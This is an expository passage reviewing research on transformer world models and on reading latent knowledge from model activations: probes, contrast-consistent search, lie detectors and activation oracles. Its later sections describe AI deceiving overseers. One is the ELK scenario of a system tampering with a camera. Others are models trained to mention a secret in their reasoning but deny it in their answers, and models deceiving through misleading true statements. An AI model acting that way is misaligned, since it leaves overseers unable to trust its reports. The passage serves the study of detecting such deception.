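Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such mistakes in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their street map had 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the compass directions from one to the other. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks. All of them chose a legal next turn almost every time. The network trained on shortest routes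 found the shortest possible route for 97% of new trips.

A network's ability to produce legal turns is weak evidence that it has learned a map, because many places allow the same turns. The paper illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random has no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

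The researchers therefore looked further ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules, implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. But if two routes lead to the same state, exactly the same sequences of moves must be possible afterwards.

A taxi's state consists of its current intersection and its destination. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east around a block, the other by going east and then north. If "east, east, north" is possible for one, it is possible for the other. In the researchers' test, a network accepts a sequence if it gives every move in the sequence a probability above 1%. It fails on a pair of routes if it accepts a sequence after one route but not after the other. The table shows the share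 of pairs that each network passed. It also shows the results of a test with detours, in which each move the network chose had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal move.

| Training routes | Pairs treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
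| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Quanta Magazine described the 1% condition as closing 1% of the streets, but the streets stayed open and only the taxi's moves changed.

A companion test measured whether the networks recognised the sequences that distinguish one state from another. The network trained on random walks recognised nearly all of them, and the one trained on shortest routes recognised only 20%. This comparison is partly unfair, because a network that learned to predict shortest routes should give a low probability to legal but roundabout moves, even if it has a perfect map. The detour test doesn't have this problem, since the network only has to choose one legal move at a time.

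Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from 6,400 routes generated by the network trained on random walks. The map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. When they took correct routes and added random errors at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than that the network had a correct map and made occasional mistakes when writing out routes.

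Large language models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time.

### An accurate map and the wrong place on it

Beckmann and colleagues later looked inside the network trained on random walks and found that its map was good. They decoded the intersections and also tested whether the network had learned how the streets connect them. They inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. It was the correct intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested. The evidence therefore covers how the network represents moves between intersections, as well as the intersections themselves.

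The network fails when it represents the taxi as being at the wrong intersection. It represents each of 4,516 intersections by a direction in its activations, but 90% of the variation among these directions lies in only 244 dimensions, which means that many of them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger, and the network then favours moves that are legal at the wrong intersection. The true signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides, but 5.4% of those in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues used to reproduce the failures.

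They confirmed this explanation by intervening on the network. When it represented a similar but wrong intersection instead of the true one, clearing the interference from the activations that encode position cut the probability of illegal moves by 80%. Strengthening the representation of the true position after every move raised the success rate on a test with detours from 63% to 72%, and the score on the same-state test from 0.52 to 0.69.

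The same-state test was also misleading about what had gone wrong. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at a shared intersection. They decoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The problems arose later, when long continuations took the network into conditions that were rare in its training.

This network therefore has a mostly accurate map of the streets but sometimes uses a false representation of the taxi's position. Cummins would call this an unforced error, because the network has a representation of the right intersection but activates another. The error would be forced if the network had no suitable representation. Most of the slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a move that is legal at the wrong intersection is usually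 legal at the right one too. However, 28% of rides with detours still failed after the correction, so the correction was either too weak or addressed only part of the problem.

The network trained on shortest routes seems to lack most of the map. Only 12.7% of intersections could be decoded from it with at least 90% accuracy. It encodes the direction of the destination and uses this to choose turns, which may help explain how it finds good routes without a reliable street map.

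### How training changes the map

Training data seem to matter most. The network trained on random walks learned a good map, but a network of the same design and size trained on altered shortest routes did not. The random-walk network also had about three times as many training routes, so the variety of the routes may not explain the whole difference.

The training task also affects how accurate the internal map is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on the taxi routes to predict their own next internal state as well as the next move, and the reconstructed map looked more like the real one. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks, this method raised the share of street connections that a probe could recover from 82% to 95%. But the better map did little to improve performance on detours,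 where the success rate rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

Training a network to predict several moves ahead can create false links in its internal model. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. When the model had to predict only the next stop, it learned only the real links. When it also had to predict the stop after that, it strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so a step from A to either one helps to predict E. Zhong and colleagues reduced such shortcuts by also training the network to match its predictions to the internal states it would reach later. With this added training, the network's routes through Manhattan were more robust to detours.

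### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict well because it accurately models something other than what researchers are looking for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts the paths of planets learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

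Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F = G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained the network further to output this force, then searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law.

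The comparison model had an advantage, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit and so is very hard to infer from its positions. But a network that used distance correctly should still have given a force that falls with the square of the distance. This network's failure to do so is good evidence that it did not rely on Newton's law when it learned the new task.

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test of what a network relies on when it learns something new. For Othello, they gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a small number of labelled games. They then checked whether it gave the same label to games that led to the same board, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one (0.71). It was worse than the untrained one at giving different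 labels to different boards (0.62 against 0.84). It was especially likely to give two boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. When they trained a network to output the board itself, its output was often wrong but still had exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

This looks like an accurate model of which moves are legal rather than of the board. However, a network could fail the test if it used an accurate model of the board to choose moves but not to learn the new labels. A network can also group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map, as the taxi network trained on random walks does.

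### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Tokens for neighbouring bins start training with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Unless the network stores positions in a more complicated form, it would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

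Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the inputs during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Two are enough in principle. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is a short time step and $M$ is the sun's mass, Newton's laws give

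$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\, GM\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}.$$

For example, let $GM$ be 1 and $\Delta t$ be 0.2, and suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

When a network was given only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with only about 0.9. When it was given 100 positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network given 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so the training task did not favor learning forces.

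Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and the network given 100 positions seems to model orbits the same way. If so, its model of their shape is accurate, and calling that model wrong would assume that its target was gravity. The model would still be inadequate for some purposes. An ellipse alone can't show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass increased by 5%, an example given in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

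By contrast, the original network's weak map of positions and inconsistent force laws suggest that it had no model of gravity. Nobody has shown that it had a model of ellipses instead.

Liu and colleagues' evidence for both models comes only from probes. Rearranging the formula above gives the force as a weighted sum of three successive positions. A linear probe might therefore find the force in any network that predicts the next position and retains the last two, whether or not it calculated the force first. By Li and colleagues' standard, such a model might not be emergent.

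Giving the planet a sudden push would be a better test. A network that uses only two positions should predict the new orbit correctly as soon as both positions come from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should make mistakes until the positions from before the push drop out of its input. If its wrong predictions followed the ellipse decoded from its activations at the time, that would be good evidence that it uses the ellipse to predict.

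## What would it take to read off what a model knows but does not say?

A network can have an accurate internal model and still give a wrong answer, so reading the internal model might sometimes be better than trusting the output. This would be most valuable where nobody can check the answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report facts that affect its predictions but that people can't see. They call such facts the system's latent knowledge, without assuming that it knows things the way a person does.

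### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system controls the devices in a vault that protects a diamond, and a person can watch the diamond only through a camera. The system includes a predictor, a network that receives the camera's images and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

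The video may look the same whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, replaces it with a fake, or tampers with the camera. But to predict the video after tampering, the predictor presumably has to infer that the tampering will happen, so this fact should affect its activations.

Developers could add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

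| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief fakes the video, then takes the diamond | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, the reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Only someone who knows about the fake can label the third case correctly. If people label such cases by watching the video, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

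Christiano and colleagues consider asking one person to tamper with the camera in ways that would fool others, and then to label the results. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent. That reporter would fail only when the system used a trick based on facts that no person knows.

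Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version of this result. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable, whether or not it is true. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that uses only the system's behaviour, and doesn't favour some equally capable systems over others, may then produce a system that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will do this. The first result shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internals.

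### When the categories don't match

One such method is to prefer simple reporters. A direct translator might only have to look up the diamond in the predictor's activations, while a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning.

But the look-up may not be simple. A person thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The predictor might instead represent what is at each point in space, and the direct translator would then have to search those points for a diamond. The predictor might also use concepts that people lack, or a tangle of computations that doesn't correspond to any concept. Christiano and colleagues call this problem *ontology mismatch* and worry most about the tangled computations. The more translation the predictor's categories require, the more complicated the direct translator becomes, while the human simulator stays the same size, so a preference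 for simplicity would eventually select the wrong reporter.

Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that people and the system share the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

### The problem in structural terms

On structural accounts, latent knowledge would be a structure that the predictor exploits and whose target is the fact in question. In the diamond example, the target is the room. The direct translator reads this structure, while the human simulator reads one whose target is the camera's images and combines it with a model of the viewer.

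This restatement suggests an experiment. Suppose the camera already shows a fake video, and researchers have found activations that seem to represent the diamond's location. They could edit these activations to represent the diamond as gone, while keeping the predicted video the same. A direct translator should change its answer from "yes" to "no", and a human simulator should not. Other predictions that depend on the diamond should also change, such as what the camera would show if someone removed the fake. If they do, the predictor itself uses the structure.

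Researchers would still have to find the right activations, and the only labels they could use to search for them come from the easy cases. Category mismatch also remains a problem. If the only mapping from activations to "the diamond is in the vault" is extremely complicated, it may be as trivial as Newman's invented relations, and nobody could tell whether it translated something the model represents or fitted by coincidence. Finally, the model may not represent the fact at all, since a predictor of images does not need to represent a theft that never affects an image, just as the octopus did not need to track the colour of the pebbles.

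A later proposal, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish the cases by how the prediction arises. Normally, the predictor outputs an image of a diamond because the diamond will be there, but after tampering it outputs the same image for a different reason. Detecting that the reason is unusual might be easier than translating everything the predictor represents.

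### Searching for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find such knowledge without labels. Its method relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts. For "Are cats mammals?", one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the activations for the two versions of question $i$. The researchers first subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each $x_i^+$, and likewise for "No", to remove the obvious difference between the words. A linear probe then converts each list of activations into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training minimises

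$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and 0 for probabilities of 1 and 0. The loss doesn't determine which answer is true, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

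Averaged over five models, the probes were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations apparently still contained answers that its output no longer gave. Most of the other models weren't misled by such prompts, so this couldn't be tested in them.

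Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the logical constraint does very little to pick out truth. Take any rule $h$ that gives each question a 0 or a 1, and set

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A thousand questions allow $2^{1000}$ such rules, and the loss is zero for all of them, so it can't be used to pick out truth. This is another case where a structure is too easy to satisfy. A linear probe may not be able to express all of these rules, but which one it learns depends on what stands out in the activations, and that need not be truth.

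Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this with film reviews. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many CCS probes separated the two added words perfectly instead. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a random opinion of each review, and the probes learned her opinion.

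In a third test, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes behaved much like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra logical constraints will help much, because a simulated person's beliefs can also be consistent. They caution that in the test with Alice's stated opinions, the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

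*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes an improvement to the method, motivated by the same difficulty. After the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not reflect knowledge either.

### Probes trained on true and false statements

Using labels removes some of this freedom, but not enough. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about animals, cities and other topics. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, the probes were 81–83% accurate. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were 37–41% accurate, worse than guessing. A probe that completely ignored "not" would score about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Further training on the original facts and on 550 negated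 statements about companies raised their accuracy to only 53–60%.

CCS failed on the same material in another way. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57%. In two of the three layers tested, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving plain sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04.

More varied training data could fix the problem with negation. Other properties that could be mistaken for truth are harder to rule out, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most people probably believe those statements too.

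Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why an accurate probe may not reveal what the model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't his beliefs, because he invests according to his original predictions. A probe could similarly extract accurate answers that play no part in what the model does.

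### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on topics where the model should have true beliefs |
| Coherence | The state respects logic and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence |
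| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output |

Uniformity is partly for researchers' benefit, because it lets them read a model's beliefs on topics where they have no labels. There is some evidence that models lack it, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

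To test whether a model uses a belief, researchers could ask it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and edit its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model uses this belief, it might recommend the newspaper. Other cases are harder to predict, because a model trying to deceive someone also benefits from true beliefs but gives different answers than an honest one.

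Coherence and use are close to what structural accounts require. Coherence requires relations among states to match logical relations among statements, and use is a form of exploitation. But a structure that represents what *people* believe could also meet all four standards, except where people are wrong, as they are about the faked video. A good test therefore needs facts that the researchers know but the model's output conceals.

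### Lies that researchers trained into models

To get such facts, researchers have trained models to hide something. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models that mention a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. Some adapt their replies to the user's gender but deny knowing it. To check that the models had learned the secret, they gave them new tasks that required it without asking about it. The models with the gender secret behaved as intended on 60 to 78% of these tasks.

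The study scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where chance is 0.5. For ordinary models prompted to lie, the median scores were 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, two activation probes scored 0.52 and 0.65, and a detector based on output probabilities scored 0.50. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. The better probe still worked well when the gender secret came from a prompt instead of training. Training a model to lie therefore seems to change or hide what that probe detects.

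Any such test involves some circularity, because researchers can show that a detector missed a lie only by first showing that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test cases therefore leave out the best-hidden lies. Some test cases may also not be lies, since a model trained to output that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned a reflex that involves no belief.

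Other researchers question whether probes should aim to sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, identify three flawed assumptions in existing truth probes and propose a probe with more than two categories. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive by making misleading statements that aren't false. A probe for false statements could easily miss these.

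### Describing activations in words

A newer approach replaces the simple probe with a language model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle adds a rescaled copy of these activations to its own (*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, 2026).

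In one test, based on the game Taboo, researchers trained a model to help a user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle recovered the word from the model's activations. Oracles also recovered biographical facts and harmful tendencies that training had put into a model, even though these didn't appear in the input text and the oracles had never been trained on activations from such a model. A simple truth probe can't do this, because it only judges statements that someone has chosen.

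*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use, which is harder to check. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

Oracles can also make things up. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that recur often enough, though this won't remove an error the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses Taboo to study another failure, in which fine-tuning makes an oracle miss a particular concept. An oracle's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

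Correct answers don't show that the model uses what the oracle read. A Taboo model must use its secret word somehow, since its hints depend on the word. But an oracle is a large language model, so it might infer "tree" from traces of hints about leaves and branches, much as a powerful probe can compute an answer itself. This is possible even when the word never appears in the text. Barenholtz found that even averaged static word vectors could often identify the emotion in stories that never named it. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one component describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description, have a similar limit. A good reconstruction shows that the description captures much of what the activations contain, but not which parts affect the output.

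Researchers could first give an ordinary language model the same hints as text. If it guesses the word as often as the oracle does, the oracle's success is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. They could then replace the part of the activations from which the oracle reads "tree" with the corresponding part for "river". If the model starts giving hints about rivers, it uses the information that the oracle read. If only the oracle's answer changes, the oracle is predicting the word from information that the model itself doesn't act on.
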